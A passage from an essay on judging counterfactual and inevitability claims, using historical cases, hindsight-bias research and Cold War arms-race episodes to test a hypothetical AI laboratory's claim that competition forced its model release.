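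Whether leaders matter is partly a question of fact. Levy cites Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. They argued that luck largely decides which attempts succeed, so later differences reflect the loss of the leader. They found that successful attempts, unlike failed ones, affected the likelihood of war and institutional change. Individual leaders can therefore make a difference despite larger forces, so someone who claims that competition would have compelled any director to release has to show that this was true in the particular case.

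Evans's remaining charge is wishful thinking. Ferguson speculated that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe might have come to resemble today's European Union, and Britain might have kept far more of its power overseas. John Charmley argued that a compromise peace with Hitler would have saved the British Empire. Evans replies that there is no evidence Germany's war aims would have been more modest without Britain in the war. He adds that Germany would probably have declared war on Britain anyway, with a better chance of winning.

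Sunstein observes that Evans is now arguing counterfactually himself. Evans may be right to criticize Ferguson and Charmley, but that would show that historians can tell a bad counterfactual from a better one. Evans's preference for "probably" doesn't set his argument apart, since Ferguson could have used the word too and Evans would presumably still have objected.

The charge of wishful thinking is still a sound warning about speakers with something to gain. Levy uses the phrase "counterfactuals of convenience" and notes that political leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that would have followed from any other choice. When a company's director says that waiting would have been ruinous and pointless, the director's confidence is poor evidence. The claim may be true, but listeners need some other reason to believe it.

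### "It would have happened anyway"

To many people, "it could have been avoided" sounds speculative while "it would have happened anyway" sounds realistic about the facts, perhaps because the second statement ends with the event that really occurred. Both statements describe what would have followed if something had been different. Oakeshott barred historians from asking what must have happened, so his rule excludes the second statement as firmly as the first.

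Evans's own account of good practice contains counterfactual claims. He says that historians like to pile up causes until an event is overdetermined, meaning that if one cause had not operated, the others would have, and the event would still have occurred. Nolan observes that when we call a development inevitable, we often mean that it would have occurred under a range of different conditions. Someone who calls a release inevitable in this sense is making several counterfactual claims, while someone who calls it avoidable needs only one alternative in which it did not happen.

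An "anyway" claim can also require a much larger change to the past than the claim it opposes. Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing war between the superpowers after 1945. Lebow discusses the political scientist John Mueller's reply that peace would have lasted anyway, because both sides were broadly satisfied, remembered the Second World War and knew how much damage another large conventional war would do. To describe a world without nuclear weapons, Mueller had to assume that much of a century of science and politics had gone differently. Lebow thinks the exercise is useful for examining a theory but does not think such a world was a realistic possibility.

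A more modest version supposes that if one trigger had been missing, another would have arrived. Accounts of the Vietnam War often treat a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another soon comes. Levy adds that the next one might have been another Vietcong attack or a deliberate American provocation. Another attack would have depended on what the Vietcong did, but a provocation would have depended on what Washington wanted, and if Washington would have provoked an incident, it was hardly forced to escalate. Similarly, a director who says that some other pressure would have made A release in May has to say whether that pressure would have come from outside or from A's own plans.

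Lebow and Levy both suppose that the 1914 assassination failed and that Russian power kept growing, but they reach opposite conclusions. Lebow thinks that by 1917 this growth would have forced Germany's generals to abandon their plan for a rapid offensive and adopt a more defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had a strong motive to fight before then, so he thinks the war would in all likelihood have happened anyway.

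Levy's argument is about as speculative as Lebow's. It covers the same two or three years and depends on whether the other conditions that favoured war in 1914 would have persisted, which Levy himself says is the first question to ask. Neither can refute the other just by calling his argument speculative. A developer has the same problem if it dismisses "the harm could have been avoided" as guesswork and then asserts that a rival would have done the same, because that claim is also speculative.

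The objection to long chains applies less to some "anyway" claims, because several routes may lead to the same result. Suppose three rivals each had an independent, even chance of releasing a model like A's by the summer. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is 87.5 percent. But if all three were waiting to copy A, or depended on the same chip supplier, their chances were not independent, and the combined chance could be far lower.

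Claims about broad outcomes are also easier to defend than claims about specific ones. Evans believes that German democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, but he admits that this does not explain why the Nazis took power in 1933 rather than an army-led dictatorship with Nazi support. Similarly, good evidence that somebody would have released a capable chatbot is much weaker evidence that somebody would have released one like the developer's, with the same safeguards.

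### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

Psychologists have found a reason to be especially careful with claims of inevitability. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes experiments on what is now called hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know that it occurred. Participants read passages of about 150 words about events they were unlikely to know. One described fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes.

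Fischhoff randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been. The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha passage from groups of 20 English-speaking students.

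| Outcome | Estimate from people who knew no outcome | Estimate from people who believed this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Although everyone had read the same account of the events, each group thought the ending it was given was more probable than people given no ending did. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this passage, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told the outcome about doubled the odds they gave it. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed improbable. However, only 2.1 percent of those who had received an ending gave it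 a probability of 100 percent.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the statement that British officers learned caution after sharp reverses. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Someone who knows that B launched in April may likewise remember B's preparations as decisive and its setbacks as trivial.

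In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students how an event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing. They still overestimated how much they would have known. In a third, participants overestimated what other people had known. These results are a reason to doubt even an honest director's recollection, a year later, that everyone could see B's launch coming.

Fischhoff allowed that some of the increase in judged probability might be justified, because people can learn something from an outcome about the forces behind it. Nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was, but he doubted that such learning explained the results.

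FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not reproduce Fischhoff's findings. Levy, writing before these attempts, considered the evidence for hindsight bias substantial. The bias is probably real, but relying on the original figures for its size would be unwise.

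Hindsight also affects the three claims about laboratory A differently. A's March release did happen, so people will tend to overrate how inevitable it was, which makes the compulsion claim and the same-actor claim seem more plausible. Hindsight helps the replacement claim in this way only if B launched its model. If B cancelled it, people who know this may think the cancellation was predictable and underrate the chance that B would have gone ahead.

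### What experts are willing to imagine

Historians and political scientists know far more about their subjects than Fischhoff's students knew about Nepal, so they might resist such effects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and Lebow examined this with foreign-policy experts. Lebow described the research in 2000, and the two published it in 2001.

In one study, experts judged when some peaceful resolution of the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent outcomes had become impossible. Logically these are the same moment, since peace is inevitable once no violent outcome remains possible. Yet the experts systematically saw considerably more room for other outcomes when the question asked about violence. An expert's opinion that an AI release was inevitable by March may therefore depend on whether the expert was asked about the release or about the ways it might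 have been stopped.

In another experiment, three groups of experts judged how inevitable the crisis had been. The first group received no extra information. The second received three points at which events might have gone differently, and the third received the same points with three arguments for the plausibility of each. The more detail the experts received, the less inevitable the crisis seemed to them.

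The experiment cannot establish that the third group had the most accurate view. Lebow acknowledges that the technique uses one bias to offset another, because people overrate the likelihood of scenarios they have pictured vividly. He cites an earlier experiment in which participants read stories about how patients' lives might go after therapy. Even after learning that the stories were purely hypothetical, they rated those futures as more likely than people who had not read them did. Nolan likewise warns that thinking about alternatives could lead people to see too much contingency in the past. A critic who has spent months imagining how a developer might have waited could make this error, just as the developer could be misled by hindsight.

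Tetlock and Lebow also found that the experts' theories influenced which alternatives they would accept. In a survey of international relations specialists, those most inclined to accept general theories, such as theories of nuclear deterrence, were the most dismissive of plausible alternatives to what had happened. They were also the most likely to argue that even if events had taken another course, something else would have led back to the same outcome. Bundy's streetcar remark makes the same argument, which is sometimes right. But someone who already believes that competition drives all AI developers can always suppose another rival when the evidence rules out the first. If B turns out to have cancelled its launch, that person will name laboratory C, but the claim that C was ready to release in April needs its own evidence.

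## Criteria for a plausible alternative

If someone names a new rival each time the evidence rules out the last one, they need a rule for which alternatives count. Scholars have proposed such rules for more than a century. The rules help identify claims that rest on no evidence or on assumptions that contradict each other, though they cannot prove what would have happened.

### Weber's objective possibility

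In 490 BC an Athenian army defeated a Persian invasion force at Marathon. The historian Eduard Meyer thought the battle had decided the future of Greek culture. In a 1906 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the sociologist Max Weber asked how a historian could know this. Book and Sword's *Max Weber vs. Eduard Meyer on Marathon* (2021) looks for the sources of their debate.

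In Weber's procedure, the historian imagines one part of the situation changed, here the Athenian victory over the Persians, and asks what general experience would then lead us to expect. The Persians liked to govern a people through its own religion, as they did with the Jews, and Greece already had oracles and mystery cults that could have served this purpose. So Weber called a Greek culture dominated by religion under Persian protection an "objective possibility".

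Weber called an outcome possible when known facts and regularities positively support it. An April release by B would be possible in this sense if B had a finished model, a booked launch event and a habit of releasing finished models promptly. "For all we know, B might have released in April" means only that nobody knows enough to rule that out.

Meyer linked the unpredictability of history to chance and free will. Yet he admitted that someone who knew a person and the circumstances could perhaps predict that person's decision with high probability. Weber replied that nature is no different, since nobody can predict the exact weather on a particular day. A judgement about what B's managers would have decided can likewise be well founded, but only as a probability.

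Weber also distinguished the cause of an event from the incident that triggered it. In March 1848, two shots in Berlin set off street fighting. If the city was so tense that almost any incident would have done the same, then the tension was what Weber called the adequate cause, and the shots were only the trigger. A director who says that something else would soon have forced A to release is making the same kind of argument, and needs evidence that A was already under that much pressure.

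Meyer's claim about Marathon is stronger for the years just after the battle than for later centuries. Persian power in Athens would follow fairly directly from a Persian victory, but concluding that Greece would then have gone without its drama and history-writing takes many more assumptions. Persian forces also did not always come as conquerors. Book and Sword mentions a third Persian army and fleet that reached Attica about a hundred years later and were warmly welcomed.

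### Ferguson's rule

Niall Ferguson proposed a stricter rule in *Virtual History*, his collection of counterfactual essays. He argued that historians should admit only alternatives that people considered at the time, as shown by a document or some other record that historians accept. This keeps out the writer's own inventions. For example, a delay until May counts as an alternative for laboratory A if the minutes of a February meeting show that somebody proposed it.

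Lebow objected that Ferguson's rule limits counterfactuals to people who kept records, to decisions they weighed carefully, and to countries where leaders felt safe writing down their thoughts. The rule also excludes accidents. In 1572 the duke of Alba fell ill during Spain's war against the Dutch rebels. His inexperienced son took command of the siege of Haarlem and rejected the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the rebellion. Under the rule, a historian could not ask what would have happened if the duke had stayed healthy.

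Ferguson himself broke the rule when he argued that Germany might have averted the First World War by enlarging its army in 1913. Lebow points out that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan.

What people thought possible is also a poor guide to what was possible. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, notes that few people at the end of the nineteenth century expected the fundamental changes in physics that soon came. The historian Paul Schroeder therefore wanted historians to consider options that contemporaries overlooked as well as those they discussed.

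Levy adds that historians should ask why an option was overlooked. The option was a plausible alternative if leaders missed it because a message was lost in an organisation that normally worked well, but not if they ignored it because they lacked the means to carry it out.

If Ferguson's rule were applied strictly to a company, a laboratory could claim that it had no alternatives because it never discussed a delay, or discussed it only in conversation and left no record. The lack of a written proposal is only weak evidence that no option existed, although a written proposal is good evidence that somebody saw one.

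### Six criteria

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, set out six criteria, which later writers have mostly adopted with changes.

Clarity means saying exactly what is supposed to change and what is supposed to follow. Levy's example is Franz Ferdinand surviving in 1914. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently depending on whether the assassin never fired, fired and missed, or killed only the archduke's wife. "No war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for several years. But each added detail makes the scenario less probable, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail. Tetlock and Belkin also wanted each thought experiment to change one cause at a time. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) objects that it is difficult to hold everything else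 equal.

Cotenability, or logical consistency, requires the supposed change to be compatible with the rest of the argument. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that American output in 1890 would have been only slightly lower without railways. He argued that canals would have expanded and that the motor car would have arrived sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways, so Fogel's argument depended on technology that its starting point seemed to rule out. Levy suggests rescuing the argument by supposing that laws or political pressure blocked railways but not the alternatives. The argument would then have to include those obstacles.

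Historical consistency, or the minimal rewrite rule, applies to both the starting point and the steps that follow. Al Gore needed only a few more valid ballots in Florida to become president in 2000, so his victory is an acceptable starting point. Virmajoki repeats an example from Tetlock and Belkin of a later step that breaks the rule. The claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet Union had not sent missiles there contradicts the record, because American leaders did not intend to invade and had rejected an invasion as too costly.

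Theoretical consistency requires each step to agree with well-established theory. In his argument about the German army, Ferguson assumes that a more powerful Germany would have been more restrained. Lebow finds no grounds for this, and thinks a larger army could just as easily have made German leaders more confident of victory and more willing to fight.

To be statistically consistent, an alternative must fit well-established statistical patterns. Sports analysts can calculate a team's chance of winning from any point in a game, so they have a good basis for saying how much a dropped pass reduced it. Researchers who study politics rarely have such figures. Levy asks what statistics could settle whether a President Gore would have invaded Iraq, and would accept other evidence, such as records of what leaders intended to do in various circumstances.

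The last criterion, projectability, requires that the general principle behind a counterfactual be testable in real cases. Suppose someone says that physicists would have accepted a new theory sooner if more of them had been young. This claim relies on Planck's principle, which Virmajoki discusses, that new scientific ideas triumph because their opponents eventually die. Researchers can look for that pattern in other sciences and periods. Tetlock and Belkin warned that without such tests we are "marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making".

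### A looser list of eight

Lebow found many of the earlier criteria "unrealistic and overly restrictive". Political science has hardly any accepted laws, so almost no claim about politics could meet a requirement to agree with established theory. The requirement can even protect bad arguments. During the cold war, many American scholars and policymakers accepted weak counterfactuals because these fitted a popular theory of Soviet expansion, which its supporters had stated too vaguely for any evidence to refute.

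Many of the most believable changes to history are illnesses, accidents and undelivered messages, which no political theory predicts. Lebow accepts such counterfactuals because he judges a counterfactual by how researchers use it, whatever its origin. Epidemiologists studying HIV, for example, may choose arbitrary infection rates to learn which measures would best slow the spread of the virus.

He also rejects James Fearon's proposal to admit only changes that would bring about the intended result and little else. The political scientist Steven Weber observed that anyone who could recognise such a change would already understand its consequences and would not need the counterfactual.

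In his own list, Lebow keeps clarity, cotenability and historical consistency. He also keeps a weaker form of theoretical consistency, which requires writers only to state the theories and assumptions they rely on. He drops the separate requirements for statistical consistency and projectability and adds four criteria.

One criterion is that enabling counterfactuals, the further changes that make the supposed change possible, must not undermine the argument. Suppose laboratory A could have waited only if its lender had dropped the demand for a March release, and the lender would have dropped it only on news that B's project was failing. An argument that B would still have released in April if A had waited then contradicts itself. A reader would notice this only by asking how A could have waited.

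A plausible alternative must also account for the connections between causes and outcomes. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election and been inclined to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, he would probably also have sent American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If those forces had overthrown Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba in which to place missiles.

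Lebow also warns against relying on long chains of steps, such as one in which a longer life for Mozart prevents both world wars. But the real outcome was not inevitable just because one alternative was unlikely, since there were many others. If a release had four mutually exclusive alternatives, each with a 20 percent chance, the release also had only a 20 percent chance. So a director who shows that each alternative was unlikely has not shown that the release was bound to happen.

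The remaining criterion is to consider what might later undo the change. Lebow claims only that his list helps eliminate poor counterfactuals, not that it can prove the others true.

### Does minimal rewrite favour accidents?

The minimal-rewrite test works best for failed assassinations, close elections and changes in the wind. Levy says the best alternatives start from an event that was more likely beforehand than what actually happened, such as the archduke surviving in 1914. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 fails the test because too much earlier history would have to change.

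Levy also does not count an option as a minimal rewrite if leaders rejected it because they thought its costs would exceed its benefits. That is reasonable for predicting what they would have done, but misleading for judging an excuse. Suppose A's directors compared March with May and chose March because it was more profitable. By Levy's standard, waiting until May would not be a minimal rewrite, because it would require different directors or different profits. But the claim that A was compelled depends on whether May was acceptable, not on how likely these directors were to choose it. Treating every well-considered choice as fixed would make the companies that calculated most carefully appear to have had the least choice.

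Schroeder complained that minor changes alter too little to explain much, while major ones alter too much. He preferred to ask what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. He concluded that the changes needed to prevent the First World War were too many and too difficult. This method suits claims of inevitability because it tests an outcome against a range of changes instead of one. Lebow thinks a small change could have prevented that war, but he doesn't consider the number of changes decisive, since several realistic ones may be more plausible than a single fanciful one.

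Zhao points out in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* that the rule doesn't specify what should change as little as possible. One of her examples resembles a replacement claim. In *Darwin Deleted*, Peter Bowler imagined a nineteenth century without Charles Darwin, in which natural selection played little or no part in theories of evolution. The historian Robert Richards objected that Alfred Russel Wallace or another naturalist would probably have developed a similar theory. Zhao interprets his objection as an appeal to minimal rewrite, because Bowler's story neglects what is known about Darwin's contemporaries. By the same reasoning, any story in which A holds back should still include B's real preparations.

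Zhao defends the rule by arguing that it helps historians choose events they can change without disturbing much else. Sauropod dinosaurs became gigantic through a long series of changes in their bodies, egg-laying and predators, so a scientist can't suppose they stayed small and leave the rest of their history intact. If A's March release resulted from two years of promises to investors, it may be more revealing to ask what would have happened if A had never made those promises.

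### A targeted change to one cause

Virmajoki thinks scholars worry too much about plausible starting points. He would simply stipulate the change, using the philosopher James Woodward's idea of an intervention, which alters one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. A falling barometer usually means a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. Pushing the needle is an intervention on the reading, and it shows that the reading doesn't cause the storm.

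In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed starlight bending near the sun during an eclipse, as Einstein had predicted. Virmajoki supposes that clouds hid the stars in order to ask what would have happened without the observation. The observation mattered just as much whether or not clouds were likely.

For laboratory A, this means setting the directors' decision to "wait" without explaining why, as an analyst with a causal model does. Lebow objects that such "surgical" changes are no more realistic than surgical air strikes, because causes interact. But an intervention holds fixed only what does not depend on the change, so the analyst cannot keep B's launch date fixed if B was responding to A. Virmajoki agrees that working out what follows is the harder problem, since it takes general principles that scholars may dispute and each effect has further effects.

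A targeted change is a better starting point for testing a replacement claim than a search for the most likely way A might have waited, because the claim is about what would have happened if A had waited, however unlikely that was. But a targeted change cannot settle a compulsion claim, because it assumes that A waits and leaves open whether waiting was a viable option.

### When later events restore the old course

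A supposed change may have its expected effect, but later events may then cancel it. Lebow calls these later events second-order counterfactuals. His example is the Spanish Armada of 1588. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that with better weather, better communication or different decisions by its commanders, Spain might have landed an army and conquered England. But they think England would soon have thrown off Spanish rule, because Philip II's successor, Philip III, was a much less capable ruler of an already overextended empire.

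An example of a same-actor claim is that, without B's plans, A would not have released in March, but the penalty clause in its contract would have forced it to release by the end of May. Levy compares such cases, including Bundy's streetcars, to a powder keg, where removing one spark makes no lasting difference if another arrives while the powder is still there.

For A, the penalty clause must still exist when B's plans are removed. If A's customer demanded the clause only because B was about to launch, removing those plans would remove both the original pressure and the backup. A might also have used the extra two months to renegotiate the contract.

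Some effects of a change may remain even if events return to their old course. Lebow notes that a brief Spanish occupation of England could have had lasting effects elsewhere in European politics. Similarly, a model released in May after two more months of testing might differ from the one released in March.

Critics of A have the same duty. If they say waiting would have prevented some harm, they need to consider whether A's May release would have caused it anyway. Because the search for further consequences could go on forever, Lebow asks only for the most likely development that could undo the result.

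### The six criteria applied to laboratory A

The director's claim is unclear without a specific definition of waiting. One version is that if A had kept its model private until the end of May and announced nothing, B would have released a comparable model to the public by the end of April.

The first criterion to check is cotenability, and Levy calls failures of it a common problem in historical counterfactuals. Suppose B had planned to launch in July but moved the date to April after hearing in January that A was aiming for March. The director imagines A holding back but still assumes B would launch in April, although B chose that date because it expected A to launch in March.

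Ferguson's argument about Germany has a similar fault. He imagines a larger German army without considering how France and Russia would have responded. Lebow calculates that if each had expanded its forces by only half as much as Germany, Germany's generals would have been in the same position as before.

The April date can stay if B had reasons for it that did not depend on A, such as its own contract. It can also stay if B had gone too far to turn back, or would not have learned of A's delay in time. If A had said nothing about the delay, B might have kept hurrying through March, believing that A was about to launch. If A had announced the delay in February, B might have gone back to July. A director who considers only the case where A says nothing has ignored an alternative that could have removed the pressure.

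B's actual launch date is not conclusive either, because A's March release may have affected it. A critic who assumes that B would have relaxed its pace needs evidence that B was watching A.

A two-month delay changes little of the known past, so historical consistency is less of a problem for the starting point. The later steps must also fit the record. If B's managers had already rejected an April launch because the model was failing its tests, the director's claim conflicts with the record, as the supposed invasion of Cuba does.

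Theory of how competition works helps less, because a laboratory that expects to be first could reasonably be expected either to hurry to win customers before anyone else arrives or to use the lack of competition to test for longer. Deciding between these expectations requires knowledge of B.

To judge statistical consistency, we would want to know how often B and similar developers kept to their planned dates. A launch plan is weaker evidence if B usually missed its dates. Estimating B's behaviour from this record is a separate task.

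As for projectability, the director seems to rely on the principle that a developer with a finished model releases it promptly whether or not a rival has released first. If that principle is right, developers who had finished models when no rival had yet released should usually have released promptly. If several held their models back, the principle is doubtful, and the prediction about B needs other support.

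### A checklist

In *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, Weber warned that a person who constantly used anatomy to guide their walking would risk stumbling. Similarly, a list of questions can't replace knowledge of the case, but it can help readers find what a claim has left out.

1. What exactly does the speaker suppose would have changed, what would have followed, and by when?
2. What shows that the alternative was available, and if nobody considered it, why not?
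3. What else would have had to change to make the alternative possible, and does that undermine the argument?
4. What does the argument keep fixed, and did any of it, especially a rival's timing, depend on the act in question?
5. What general principle connects the change to the result, and does it hold in other real cases?
6. How many uncertain steps are there, and could the result have come about by another route?
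7. Could a later event have restored the old course, and would it still have occurred after the supposed change?
8. Does the opposing counterfactual do better or worse on the same questions?

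## Checking a claim of compulsion against records and similar cases

A checklist can show what a compulsion claim leaves out, but supplying the missing information requires evidence. Some of it is in records of what the actor knew and considered. The rest comes from restraint cases, in which actors faced similar pressure and did not act.

### What records can show

The best records were made before the decision, when people did not yet have to defend it. A February budget that sets out the cost of a two-month delay is better evidence than an interview in June. Levy writes that judging a leader's responsibility requires identifying the choices the leader had and the likely consequences of each, and an option with a cost estimate supplies both. Whether such a record supports the claim of compulsion depends on its figures. If laboratory A's accountants found that waiting until May would cost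 4 percent of the year's revenue, A had a tolerable alternative and turned it down. If they found that the money would run out in April, the budget supports the director's claim.

Records of what A believed about B help explain why A acted. They don't show that the danger was real, just as Hilda's fear didn't show that the robber's gun was loaded. An investigator also needs B's records to establish that, and those may stay closed for decades.

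A director who expects a lawsuit or a biography may also have the minutes state that the board had no choice, and keep the real argument off paper. Working documents, such as server orders and hiring plans, are harder to slant in this way because people needed them to do their jobs. If A paid for its March launch event in December, before anyone at A had heard of B's plans, the February minutes about B look like a justification for a decision A had already made.

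### Hoops and smoking guns

One way to use such evidence is what political scientists call process tracing. The investigator works out what traces an explanation should have left if it were true, then looks for them. Some traces prove much more than others, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the main kinds.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to survive, though passing proves little. Suppose A's director says that a lender's ultimatum forced A to release a model. The claim fails if A received the ultimatum after deciding on the release. If A received it earlier, the claim survives, but A might have released the model without it.

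A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. An example would be a February message in which A's directors agree to cancel the release if the lender relents, together with accounts showing that A could not pay its staff without the loan. Finding both would nearly confirm the claim, but not finding them would barely weaken it, because a company can be under real pressure without anyone writing such a message.

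Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun and less damaging than a failed hoop test. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to decide how much it should count. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking it 50 percent likely that A was compelled. She then finds minutes showing that A costed a delay. She judges that there was a 20 percent chance of such minutes if A was compelled, since a board with no way out has little reason to price one, and a 60 percent chance if it was not. Her new probability that A was compelled is

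(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25 percent.

The minutes were three times as likely if A had a choice as if A was compelled, so an investigator who started at even odds would end at three to one against compulsion. One who started 80 percent confident that A was compelled would end at about 57 percent.

The answer depends on the figures of 20 and 60, which are judgements. If A's board routinely estimates the cost of a delay before every release, the minutes are equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and the investigator should stay at 50 percent. She also can't count a memo that only summarises the minutes as separate evidence.

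By the same arithmetic, missing records weaken the evidence. If A kept all its minutes and none contains an estimate of what a delay would cost, the probability of compulsion rises from 50 to 67 percent. If A lost half its minutes at random, finding no estimate in the rest raises it only to 56 percent, because the lost half may have contained one. If A was more likely to destroy minutes that embarrassed it, finding no estimate supports the director even less.

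### The race with a German atomic bomb

In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging an American atomic effort. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years, and after the war he opposed nuclear weapons for decades. He helped start the American programme because he believed that Hitler's scientists were ahead. Haydn Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* that he was wrong. German leaders considered a crash programme and decided against it in June 1942, because they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that by the end of 1942 the Germans thought a bomb project unlikely to succeed, and that they continued their research but never turned it into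 an industrial programme.

Records from the time show how American beliefs changed. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States was due to have any. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. His warning also helped him argue for faster work on his own project. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, answered in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while any real possibility remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the scientific head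 of Alsos, Groves's mission to investigate the German work, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one soon.

Whether fear of Germany left the United States no choice therefore depends on the date. In early 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been unacceptable by any standard, so even a modest chance of one made it reasonable to start. But Germany was not in fact about to build a bomb, so this shows only that American leaders believed they were forced to act.

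By late 1944 even the belief was hard to defend. If fear of Germany had been the project's only motive, work should have slowed as the fear faded, but it continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory because his reason for working there no longer applied, and no other scientist followed him. By then the United States meant to use the bomb against Japan. The German threat can explain why the project began, but if a director had cited it in 1945 as the reason the work had to continue, that claim would have failed a hoop test.

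Belfield also suggests that the scientists' campaign brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. In its peak year the project cost 0.4 percent of American national income, which he thinks a peacetime government would have struggled to justify. He adds that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because its spies had penetrated the project. Both points make it likely that the weapons would have come later without the campaign, but we can't tell from them how much later.

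### The missile gap

Belfield's second case began in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A government panel warned in the Gaither Report of a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. By summer 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. A lead that large might have let the Soviet Union destroy most American bombers on the ground.

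Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, spent seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and another analyst in his twenties did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Giving up money is better evidence of sincere belief than an official's speech, but it is not evidence about Soviet missiles. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four missiles at a single site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had lied when he boasted of producing missiles "like sausages". A rival's announcements are poor evidence of its plans when it gains by looking strong, as laboratory B does if it is trying to impress investors.

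The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's memoir, which he wrote long afterwards as an opponent of nuclear weapons, so Belfield's account of the missile gap relies heavily on one participant's later recollections. Anyone checking a claim about "what everyone knew" should also look for objections made at the time. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the Army and the Navy disputed the missile gap, but officials sidelined their objections and kept the true state of the Soviet forces secret for years. The high estimates came partly from the Air Force, which was to operate many of the new American missiles.

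Belfield finds the same error in the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 of the M-4 bombers that had caused the alarm. But he chose these cases because the fears were mistaken, so they can't show how often such fears are mistaken. He also mentions an error in the other direction, an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it needed four years.

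### The hydrogen bomb decision

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, raised the question of whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, put the question to the government in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. They wrote that the weapon could obliterate 100 square miles or more, and that the Commission could not settle the question alone.

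The government's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) under J. Robert Oppenheimer, had reported on 30 October, three months before President Truman decided. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Six wanted the United States to commit never to build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

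The six answered the race argument. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, and they thought an American programme would not deter it from trying to build one. If it used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The committee also recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Its members could have been wrong, but their report shows that when Truman ordered work on the Super to continue, he had a detailed alternative, a larger atomic arsenal without the Super, from people qualified to judge it.

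Supporters of the bomb had argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They were guessing, because the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until its first test in August 1953 (Holloway, 1996, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*). Soviet sources later showed that the supporters had guessed partly right, and that Truman's decision did not start the Soviet programme. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) describes theoretical work from 1946, a government order for research in June 1948, and a promising design that Andrei Sakharov conceived that autumn.

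It does seem to have speeded it up. The table follows Goncharov's chronology, including its continuation in *The Race Accelerates*.

| American event | Soviet step that followed |
|---|---|
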